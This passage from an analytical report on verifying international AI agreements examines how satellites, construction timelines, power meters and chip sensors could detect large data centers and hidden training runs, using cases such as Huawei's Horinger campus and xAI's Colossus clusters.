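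Most of these owners had exaggerated their progress. A state breaking an agreement would instead want to report less than it had built. The same images would reveal an understatement just as well if the equipment stood outside, but an owner with something to hide would have a reason to move it indoors.

### Horinger: a test in China

American data centers are unusually easy to study because of their permits and their owners' public statements. Huawei, China's leading AI chip developer, has built a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that is harder to study. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the campus's computing capacity mainly from satellite images in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

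The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, so Cottier and Bye used cooling equipment to work out which ones held AI chips. Modern AI servers often use over ten times as much power in the same space as the average server, so they need more cooling. In the north zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling equipment. Buildings in the south and west zones had many more towers, so Cottier and Bye ruled out the north zone. They then applied Epoch AI's cooling model to the four buildings that looked complete and had dense cooling equipment, and estimated 286 MW of IT power capacity.

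Satellite images showed signs that three of the four buildings were running. One image showed what seemed to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, colored ghost images surrounded some fans, which happens because a satellite camera records each color at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. The images also made it possible to date the start of operations quite closely. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a crane still stood over one building on March 5, 2026, and some of its cooling towers showed no vapor. By May 12, its fans were turning and cars stood outside.

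To convert power into a number of chips, the researchers needed data that the images could not provide. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips went into service four months after sale. They also multiplied the capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of server racks in use in the area, which gave 170 MW for the three running buildings. The result was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

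The estimate is precise enough to show that Horinger is far behind Colossus 2, which has about 14 times as much computing capacity. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. But if an agreement required states to declare every site above, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents, these images could not establish whether Horinger was over that line.

Cottier and Bye had some indirect support for their count. It would mean that Horinger had used about 11 percent of the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March, which is plausible but doesn't confirm the count. The site was not secret. Work began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, Huawei's documents mentioned servers designed for training large models, and a local government reported the completion of a fourth building. The case shows that outsiders can measure an unconcealed site in China to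 within a factor of about two, but not how soon they would have noticed an unannounced one.

At other Chinese sites, even the owner of the chips is uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia has 221 MW of power and 123,000 H100-equivalents. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips there.

### How much of the world's AI compute analysts have mapped

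When Epoch AI launched its dataset in November 2025, the sites in it held an estimated 15 percent of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Some press reports have wrongly described this as the hidden share, but others, including 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, quoted it correctly.

Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* dataset has grown quickly, from 75 campuses in August 2026 to 86 sites by mid-September and 96 now. The current sites have 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimated that the dataset covered 44 percent of global AI compute in mid-September and 46 percent on December 3. The December estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

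Some of the missing half may be in visible sites that Epoch AI has not yet studied. It mostly studies the largest sites, concentrates on those that opened in 2024 or later, and began with the United States. Its coverage rose from 15 to 46 percent in about a year, which suggests that researchers had been limited more by time than by a lack of visible sites. Epoch AI also notes that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. These smaller sites would matter less to a verifier looking for single large clusters than to one trying to account for every chip.

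The number of candidates is a bigger difficulty, especially in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, maps more than 1,000 Chinese data center facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 GW. It reports that earlier published estimates of the country's capacity differed by a factor of 15. In 1984, by comparison, American analysts had only six Soviet radar sites of the Krasnoyarsk type to watch. Most of the Chinese facilities are surely too small for frontier training, but somebody has to confirm that for each one.

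### Why small sites disappear from view

In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the program identified every site in the sample with more than 10 MW of power. It missed the only four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

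Four misses are too few to establish the smallest site the program can recognize. Since the largest missed site had 3.2 MW and the sample had no sites between that and 10 MW, the program might have recognized a site of 5 or 8 MW. The result also doesn't show how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centers, which would matter a great deal in a search of a whole country. If a country had 100 large data centers and a million other big buildings, and the program wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, analysts would have to sort through 10,000 false alarms to find the 100 real sites.

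Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, also give a physical reason to expect a limit near 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and could fit into a building of 2,000 square meters. It would give off 5,000 watts of heat per square meter of floor, about five times what strong sunlight delivers. To remove that heat, an owner would use large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of large towers beside a small building is conspicuous.

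A data center with 1,000 H100s gives off only 1 MW of heat, which air-cooled chillers can handle. These chillers are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use them. The building still gives off an unusual amount of heat for its size, but its cooling equipment looks ordinary. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but their pictures would show the same boxes, and the other state can bar them from its airspace.

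A hundred H100s need about 100 kilowatts and fit into a 12-meter shipping container. Packaged air-conditioning units can cool them, and 43 percent of American commercial buildings have such units. From the outside, the container looks like countless others. It would also be hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of businesses use as much power.

Smaller data centers are also more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At the 0.1 MW threshold, analysts would have many more sites to check and less evidence about each.

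Sites slightly above the limit are visible, but researchers rely more heavily on other evidence to measure them. Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta*, for example, uses company disclosures and regulatory filings as well as images to assess a 17 MW site in Atlanta with about 11,000 H100-equivalents.

Satellites detect heat, but an agreement would probably set its threshold in compute, and newer chips do more computing per watt. Ten megawatts corresponds to 10,000 H100-equivalents only if the chips are H100s. Epoch AI projects that a fourth building at Google's Omaha site will open in 2028 with 79 MW of IT power and about 304,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would have about 38,000. Unless detection methods improve, the largest data center that satellites might miss will have more compute with each generation of chips.

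The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies with better satellites may be able to find smaller sites. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide one well above 10 MW, and according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), an ordinary-looking industrial building is an easier hiding place than the seabed. For such cases, Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), recommend combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites.

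### Data centers in orbit

Data centers in space would be hard to hide but hard to inspect. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from an institute at the University of Virginia, describes them as unlikely to match the cost of sites on the ground in the near term, but presents a Chinese project, the Three Body Computing Constellation, as part of a wider military and intelligence strategy. A satellite can shed heat only by radiating it into space, which requires a large surface. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a 16 MW satellite whose panels would radiate about 370 watts per square meter, so it would need about 43,000 square meters of panels, the area of about six soccer fields. Space-tracking radars would almost certainly detect an object that large, but inspectors could not visit it to see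 what its chips were doing.

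## How long large data centers take to build, and how much warning that gives

Large AI data centers take much less time to build than the Soviet radars did. A new campus takes one to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt, and its first building may open after little more than a year. The fastest large project on record, xAI's first cluster in Memphis, took about four months because the company moved into an existing building. A government that discovered such a project halfway through would have about two months before the data center started operating. The Krasnoyarsk radar was still at least four and a half years from operation when an American satellite found it.

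### Recorded construction times

Epoch AI dates the start of construction to the first visible land clearing or building work. It dates first operation from official documents or from images of a finished building with cooling and power equipment. By default, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, so some of its opening dates are partly estimates.

The range of one to 3.6 years comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It is the time to reach a gigawatt of total power, which includes cooling as well as computers. The lower end was xAI's forecast of 12 months for Colossus 2. Judging by the dates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site passed a gigawatt 13 to 15 months after land clearing began. Meta's Prometheus site is further behind its forecast. Epoch AI expected it to reach a gigawatt in May 2026, but it is still outside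 Epoch AI's list of the five largest sites, so its computers have less than 473 MW of power.

Large campuses open in stages, and one modern building can exceed 100,000 H100-equivalents. If an agreement sets its threshold at, say, that level, the date the first building opens matters more than the date the campus reaches a full gigawatt. The table below gives the time from the start of work to the first large block of capacity at six sites. The Memphis times come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and its page on Colossus 2, Horinger's from Epoch AI, and Abilene's from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The other two come from Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data.

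| Site | Type of project | Time | Power reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Memphis | Refit of an industrial building | 4 months | 139 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Refit of a warehouse | 8 months | 239 MW |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | New campus | 13 months | 147 MW |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei, China | New cooling for existing buildings | 14 months | 85 MW |
| CoreWeave, Norway | New building | 18 months | 42 MW |
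| Huawei, Horinger, China | New campus | 20 months | 42 MW |

### What sets the pace in each country

In the United States, getting electricity is usually the slowest part of building a large data center. Phillips-Robins and colleagues analyzed 20 American sites in Epoch AI's data. Sites that generated their own power took an average of 13 months to start operating, while those that relied on the grid took 25. Grid connections often require large transformers, which take more than two years to arrive on average. Generating power on site avoids that wait, but buyers wait two to three years or more for large gas turbines, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. The researchers therefore expect future projects to take longer, about 18 months with on-site power and 30 with the grid.

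Builders work on the power supply and the building at the same time, so one may be finished before the other. At a Microsoft site in San Antonio, Texas, two data halls already had their chillers but probably did not start operating until July 2024, when the substation was ready. Permits need not cause much delay. On January 11, 2025, the operator of the Abilene site applied to run ten gas turbines, and Texas approved them 11 days later. Specialist firms do much of the early planning before selling the prepared sites to technology companies, so the recorded times don't include this work.

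Power is less of an obstacle in the United Arab Emirates, where officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 22 months to first operation there, compared with 24 in the United States, averaged across both kinds of power supply. The Emirati figure depends heavily on one unfinished project, Stargate UAE. It also does not account for the recent war between the United States and Iran, which the researchers think could add six months to a year.

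At Ajman, also in the Emirates, construction itself was slow. In October 2024 the data center's owner, Khazna, said it would finish the data center within 15 months, but after 13 months workers had not completed the roof. By then Khazna had postponed the first phase to December 2026, about 26 months after the announcement. The Federation of American Scientists considers the later date more realistic, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation.

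In China, the supply of chips probably determines how quickly large data centers can start operating. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that the country has enough electricity and land for all the chips it is likely to make. One building at Horinger was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from several cooling towers, but did not start operating until May 2026. A lack of chips would explain the delay, but Epoch AI does not give a reason, and the missing towers may also have contributed.

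A finished shell that still lacks its chips is a problem for a verifier, because most of the visible construction is already over. For another building at Horinger, Epoch AI assumes that installing the servers takes only three months. A state with chips in storage and an empty building with power and cooling would have a lead time closer to three months than to the two years it took to put up the building.

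### The Memphis build

xAI built its first Colossus cluster in a former Electrolux building in Memphis. Epoch AI dates the start of work to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. It estimates that the building had 25,000 H100-equivalents by August 11 and 100,000 by September 2, 131 days after the start. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk said that the project had taken 122 days "from start to finish". xAI says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that others had told it to expect 24 months.

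Installing the chips took very little of this time. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied them, says that training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. xAI saved most of its time by using an existing building and mobile gas generators, which let it start before it had enough grid power. Cleanview reports that the cluster powered up four months after the first generators arrived. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that xAI ran turbines before it had formal air permits, and consider the project unrepresentative for that reason.

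Epoch AI's dates rely partly on Musk's statements, and xAI's figures do not all agree. The company says it doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days, but in its timeline the doubling came 276 days after groundbreaking, or 154 days after the initial 122-day build. The 92 days may cover only part of the work. Even on the slower count, xAI had 200,000 chips running within ten months of groundbreaking.

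xAI then repeated the method on a larger scale. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, report that the company bought a warehouse in March 2025 and had 119 chillers on site by August 22. They estimate that the chillers could cool about 200 MW of equipment, and that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had taken 15 months to build that much capacity. The first computers were running by October. To get power quickly, xAI installed rented gas turbines at a former power plant in Mississippi, where regulators let it run them for up to 12 months without a permit.

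Neither project was secret, and rows of generators and chillers made both easy to see. The two projects show how fast a determined builder can work when it does not need to hide.

### Why refits and new chips are harder to notice

The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages of building a new data center in the order satellites can see them. Workers clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add a roof and walls, and then install the outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. In a refit of an existing building, the earlier stages happened years ago for another purpose, so an analyst may see nothing until the outdoor equipment goes in.

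How much an analyst can see of a refit depends on what the building already has. Alibaba's refit at its Zhangbei site required new chillers, so Epoch AI could follow the work from July 2024 until it finished around January 2026. An image from December 2025 helped show which chillers were running, because snow lay in the fan openings of the idle ones. A planned refit can also turn into new construction. In June 2024 Core Scientific, a data center company, announced that it would rebuild a site in Dalton, Georgia, for AI and open it in the first half of 2025. In May 2025 the site was a cleared pad, and the new building wasn't finished until that autumn.

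A building with spare power and cooling may show no outward change when AI chips are installed. In Atlanta, xAI put about 11,000 H100s and some older chips into part of a building shared with other tenants. Epoch AI could not attribute the building's cooling to xAI alone, and it took its tentative opening date for the cluster, February 2025, from a press report. This cluster is small, but a larger shared building would cause the same difficulty.

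Replacing chips in a working AI data center is harder still to detect. Owners normally replace servers every three to six years, so a delivery is no evidence of a violation, and the building and its power supply can stay the same. At Zhangbei, 169 MW supports about 213,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips, which together have the computing speed of only 32,000 H100s. Colossus 2 gets about 1,175 H100-equivalents from each megawatt. At that rate, Zhangbei would have

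169 MW × 1,175 ≈ 199,000 H100-equivalents,

about six times its present capacity, for the same electricity and heat. The owner might need different cooling inside the building, because newer servers pack more power into each rack, and American export controls limit China's access to such chips. But a site could move from well below a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents to well above it without any change that a satellite would be likely to show.

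### Warning time for a radar, a new campus and a refit

The earlier formula for warning time (lead time *L* minus detection delay *d*, plus any further time *a* before the violator gains a real advantage) also works for data centers. Here *a* is at least the length of the training run. Testing the model and putting it to use would also take time, but how much is hard to say, so the calculation leaves it out.

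Suppose that the run takes three months. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would perform

(4 × 10¹⁹) × 86,400 × 90 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

in that time, about 17 times as much as the example run at the start. A larger site would finish the same run sooner. Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, would need about eight days. A gigawatt campus therefore adds three months of warning only if its owner uses it for a much larger run.

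The detection delay depends on whether analysts know where to look. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days when the sky is clear, so analysts watching the right place could notice land clearing within a month. Without a tip, they might not recognize a data center until its cooling equipment appears. In a new building, this happens after the roof is on, and by Epoch AI's rule the roof is on about five months before operation. At Colossus 2, the 119 chillers were in place about two months before the image that Epoch AI interprets as showing the first computers in operation.

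The next table uses both assumptions and gives all figures in months. In it, a full gigawatt campus takes 24 months to build, its first building takes 13, as at Abilene, and a refit takes four, as at the first Colossus.

| Case | *L* | *d* | Warning before operation | Warning with a three-month run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 84 | 30 | 54 | Does not apply |
| Full gigawatt campus, noticed early | 24 | 1 | 23 | 26 |
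| Full gigawatt campus, noticed late | 24 | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| First building, noticed early | 13 | 1 | 12 | 15 |
| First building, noticed late | 13 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Refitted building, noticed early | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Refitted building, noticed late | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Slow construction gives a verifier more warning only if the verifier can identify the project early. If analysts can recognize a first building only by its cooling equipment, they get about five months of warning before it operates, whether it took one year or three to build.

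A delay as long as the one at Krasnoyarsk would remove the warning altogether. If analysts took 30 months to notice a gigawatt campus, the calculation would be

24 − 30 + 3 = −3 months,

so the training run would have ended three months before anyone noticed the site. Such a long delay is unlikely for an open construction site today, given how often satellites take pictures. It is more plausible for a refit in a building with its own power and cooling. For a chip replacement, satellites may give no warning at all, and a verifier would need evidence from inside the building.

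### How long a government needs to respond

After seeing a suspicious image, a government must get sharper ones, settle disagreements among its analysts and confront the other side. It may then have to wait for an explanation or a visit before it decides what to do. At Krasnoyarsk, 50 months passed between the discovery and the congressional group's visit, and construction stopped a month later. The warning times for data centers in the table are all far shorter than that.

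Krasnoyarsk is a pessimistic guide to how long a correction takes, because the radar posed little immediate danger and Washington could wait. The extra gas turbines at the first Colossus site are a more favorable case, since the photographs were public and the company was subject to local regulators. An aerial photograph showed the turbines on March 31, 2025, and a satellite image from October 19 showed that they were gone. The correction therefore took up to six and a half months, still longer than the five months available when a refit is noticed late.

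If two governments could cut the time they need to confirm a violation to three months, they would still have about nine months to negotiate before the first building of a new campus opened, provided they noticed the campus early. If they noticed a refit late, the cluster would already have been running for a month when they confirmed the violation, and they would have two months left to stop the training run. To act that fast, they would probably need to have agreed in advance on deadlines for answering questions and admitting inspectors.

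### How far these times apply to a state in a hurry

Most published build times are for projects that companies announced publicly, in countries where outsiders could check them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that Epoch AI may favor unusually large and fast projects. They have moderate to high confidence in their American estimates and less in those for the nine other countries they studied, and they give no estimates for China. The Chinese evidence is thin. Apart from the upgrade at Zhangbei, it is mainly Horinger and a similar Huawei building at Wuhu, which Epoch AI estimates took about 550 days to become fully operational.

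American companies already have strong reasons to hurry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay would cost the owner of a 100 MW site $543 million over the site's life, more than if electricity prices doubled. A state could therefore save little time just by paying more. But it could use powers that a company lacks to ignore permits, take transformers and turbines that others had ordered, cut power to other customers, or seize a building that already had what it needed.

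An agreement might let a violator build a large data center faster. Waits for turbines and transformers are currently long partly because so many companies are building at once. If an agreement slowed commercial construction, a violator could use the spare equipment and half-finished buildings left over. Lead times measured during a boom may therefore overstate the time a violator would need.

Secrecy would slow construction. The Memphis projects were fast partly because xAI could place generators and chillers wherever there was room. A state hiding a data center would have to fit this equipment indoors or disguise it, and nobody has published a construction time for a large AI data center built that way. But the state could do much of this work before analysts had any reason to suspect the building, in which case the longer construction time would not give the other side more warning.

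## Telling permitted from forbidden use: commercial data centers as dual-use facilities

The Krasnoyarsk radar's location was enough to violate the ABM Treaty. An AI agreement would allow most large data centers and forbid only some of the work done inside them. Satellites cannot see that work, but sensors on the chips or on a site's power cable may reveal it. In tests published in 2026, researchers using such sensors recognized training correctly about 97 or 98 percent of the time. They did worse against some kinds of disguised training, and none of the tests took place in a large working data center.

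Radars were also dual-use, as the dispute over Krasnoyarsk showed, but data centers are much more so. A radar had a handful of uses, all governmental, and its owner had to rebuild it to point it in another direction. A data center's operator can switch from serving paying customers to training a forbidden model on the same day by starting a different program.

### How much of the work is commercial

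Inference and research appear to take a growing share of spending on AI infrastructure, as Brookings noted. A rough calculation shows how quickly serving customers can overtake training. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Of the six operations per weight and text fragment in the usual rule of thumb, two therefore belong to the forward pass, which is the only part that inference needs. The earlier example of a model with 300 billion weights took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Serving customers would use the same amount after

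1.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 3 × 10¹¹) = 3 × 10¹³ fragments.

If 100 million people each used 10,000 fragments a day, the service would reach that total in 30 days. With a billion such users, it would take three days.

Commercial work on this scale makes a ban on large data centers expensive, and it also helps a violator hide forbidden use. A tenth of Colossus 2 would be about 110,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the cluster in the earlier example of a three-month training run. The other nine-tenths could keep serving customers, and the site would look much the same from above.

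### Vaynman and Volpe's theory of dual use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that two properties of a technology shape the prospects for controlling it. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. States need closer monitoring when uses are hard to distinguish. When a technology is highly integrated, close monitoring is dangerous because inspectors may learn secrets about much more than what they came to check.

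A technology that is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated falls into what the two political scientists call the "dead zone", where states need inspections but find them too risky to allow. They tested the theory on 24 military technologies, splitting some by period to get 29 cases. Five fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970, and biological technology since 1953. Only the biological case produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol. The pattern fits the theory, though five cases are few and states had little reason to ban motor vehicles anyway.

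Vaynman and Volpe's list leaves out components, support functions and means of production, so it includes neither radars nor data centers. The nearest entry is air defense, which they rate as easy to distinguish and highly integrated. They note that states verified limits on strategic air defense using only national technical means. The table below applies their four criteria for distinguishability to large radars and AI data centers.

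| Criterion | Large radar | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Warning and battle-management antennas looked alike, apart from details such as tilt | The same chips do permitted and forbidden work |
| Development | Much the same construction for either purpose | The same construction for either purpose |
| Deployment | Position and direction showed whether a warning radar obeyed the treaty | No outward difference |
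| Speed of conversion | Years to move or turn, though a new data link could be quick and invisible | The time it takes to start another program |

Radars do better mainly because of the last two rows, which partly reflect the treaty itself. Without the location rule, a large radar's permitted and forbidden uses would have been hard to tell apart, but it would still have had only a few specialized uses. Vaynman and Volpe place nuclear technology in the same category, and states did accept nuclear inspections. The location rule made satellites sufficient to establish a violation.

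Data centers seem to belong in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe expect the attempt to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", but their own cases give some reasons to question this forecast.

Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, and the talks failed largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Permitted and forbidden uses of data centers could also become easier to tell apart if companies ran their commercial services on chips that could only do inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements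 About AI Development* lists such chips among the tools whose development would have to start early.

The chemical industry is another encouraging case. Its products are hard to tell from weapons ingredients and are used throughout the economy, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe's explanation is that chemical weapons played a small role in most armed forces, so inspections could expose few military secrets. Companies had secrets of their own and pressed for limits on the inspectors. Data centers would resemble chemical plants in this respect only if military work stayed out of the commercial sites.

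Another factor in the theory is whether an observer can tell military from civilian use, but an AI agreement might not base its rules on that distinction. It could forbid a private company's large training run and permit an army's use of a finished model. The verifier would then have to tell large training runs from all other uses, and researchers can test how well that works.

### What a power meter at the edge of the site can tell

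Satellites can show that a data center is running and roughly how much power it could use, but not what it is computing. Philip Farley, an American official, described the same limit for nuclear plants in 1967. He wrote that governments could often find the plants without help, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection".

Training draws power in a rhythm that inference normally lacks. The chips compute at high power, then draw less while they exchange adjustments to the weights, and they repeat this about once a second. A satellite that passes every few days can't follow this cycle. A meter on the site's main power cable might, and inspectors could install one without entering the computer halls. The other state would still have to allow the meter and not tamper with it.

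Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated what such a meter would record. The rhythm of real training drifts because each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, so they used a sonar technique for tracking a slowly changing tone. With five minutes of data, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of recordings without a large training run. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

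They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Random pauses between steps hid at most a quarter of the five-minute recordings and more than doubled the time needed for training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid more than half. The most successful version hid 73 percent of the recordings, but over a full day the meter still detected 87 percent of the runs. In a small experiment, a model trained this way also needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same quality. At that rate, a three-month run would take almost six months and give the other side nearly three more months of warning.

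These results come from a simulation, and the researchers invented its inference part without checking it against measurements. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm, and operators may install them simply to protect the grid from power swings. The verifier would then need a second meter between the batteries and the chips. A permitted small training run would produce the same kind of rhythm as a forbidden one, so the meter is most useful at a site whose owner has declared that no training happens there.

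### What sensors on the chips can tell

Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use and other physical measurements. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these signals once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Training was involved in 867 of the runs, including 421 in which the researchers tried to disguise it. The rest were inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and similar work. Their program classified 98.2 percent of the samples correctly.

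To test the program on unfamiliar disguises, they divided the disguises into 20 families and tested it on each family after training it on the others. Accuracy averaged 92 percent but was below 90 percent for five families. The lowest accuracy, 43 percent, was for a disguise that mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts only a small part of a model, so each update is brief and easy to hide among other work.

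The readings also pass through equipment that the operator controls, so a state could replay an old recording of permitted work while its chips trained a model. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that special hardware protects the readings, but such protection does not yet exist.

An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, using 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. With models it had not seen before, their program separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights, because memory speed limits the chip during that step.

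Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. Diluted LoRA was again the hardest to detect. The program recognized 48 to 88 percent of it, depending on the model, but adding a rule to detect the dip raised that to at least 98 percent. LoRA adapts an existing model, so this weakness matters less for a ban on training large new models.

The later phases of training, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results, may pose a more serious difficulty. While the model writes its attempts, the chips are doing inference, and updates to the weights may be rare. This is close to the mixture that was hardest for both programs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that future agreements may need to cover this later training, or inference itself.

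### Comparing the chips with what the owner declared

A verifier can learn what the declared work looks like and investigate anything else, without having to learn what forbidden work looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. His program was given examples only of the declared inference and the idle chip. It still detected all 188 episodes in which he alternated inference with hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

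One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but even a low rate is a problem at full scale. At a site with 100,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour.

A large training run would set off thousands of alarms together, so inspectors could ignore isolated ones. An experiment on a single chip can't show how well that would work, since a change in customer demand might also affect thousands of chips at once.

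The operator can also sabotage the method at the start, because the inspectors must record the declared work on the operator's own chips. Kimpson set the alarm threshold with 340 five-second recordings, about 28 minutes in all. When he added 18 recordings of training, which total 90 seconds, the program stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether. There was no sign of a fault, and the program still passed the obvious test, in which inspectors run undisguised training to check that the alarm works.

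### Measuring how much computing took place

A compute threshold raises a different question: how many operations did the chips perform? Every operation uses energy, so an electricity meter seems a natural way to count them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why this works badly against an operator who cheats. The meter gives only a total:

energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead.

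On an Nvidia A100 chip, an operation in a common 16-bit number format took anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. A cheater can do the declared work at the low end and spend the savings on hidden work, while the verifier must allow for the high end. Hidden operations in a simpler 8-bit format cost as little as 0.51 picojoules. If the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity, the savings pay for hidden work equal to

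0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.90

of that capacity. Uncertainty about the power that an idle chip draws adds another 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The chip also has time for this work, because it runs the 8-bit format twice as fast and has 58 percent of its time left (2 × 0.58 = 1.16). In the worst case, then, a power meter cannot rule out more hidden work than the chip could do at full speed in the declared format.

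This is an upper limit that assumes every condition favors the cheater. A schedule the researchers constructed hid at least 0.41. The limit falls to 0.66 if the hidden work must also use the 16-bit format. It falls to 0.059 under the strictest conditions they considered, which include letting the verifier repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions. If even that fraction applied to a large site such as Colossus 2, it would leave room for about 65,000 H100-equivalents of hidden work.

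### Network traffic and spot checks

Training and inference also differ in how much data the chips exchange. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Suppose that one group writes 100,000 text fragments a second for customers, at four bytes each. It then needs to send out only 0.4 megabytes a second. A full set of adjustments for a model with 300 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, is 600 gigabytes. Sending it over such a connection would take

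600,000 MB ÷ 0.4 MB per second = 1.5 million seconds,

or about 17 days, whereas conventional training exchanges adjustments every few seconds. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to see any programs. A service that produced video would need much faster connections, however, and low-communication training aims to reduce exactly the traffic that this limit blocks.

A more demanding approach is to check the computing itself. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on the network cables capture evidence of what the chips are doing. The operator keeps the full records but commits to them in a way that prevents later changes. The verifier can then demand a random sample of the records, and a secure computer examines it and reports the results in a format agreed beforehand. The system repeats calculations and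 compares the answers, so neither side has to trust the other's equipment.

Random checks are powerful because a large violation leaves many traces. Suppose that a forbidden run requires 5,000 false records and the verifier examines one record in every thousand. The chance of missing all of them is

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 percent.

This assumes that the devices capture all the traffic and that the check detects false records. Engineers still have to show that both are possible.

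### How ready these tools are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check what large groups of chips are doing. Three are technical and use security features in the chips, devices on the network, or physical sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement. States could set up whistleblower programs and interviews fairly soon, but a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress.

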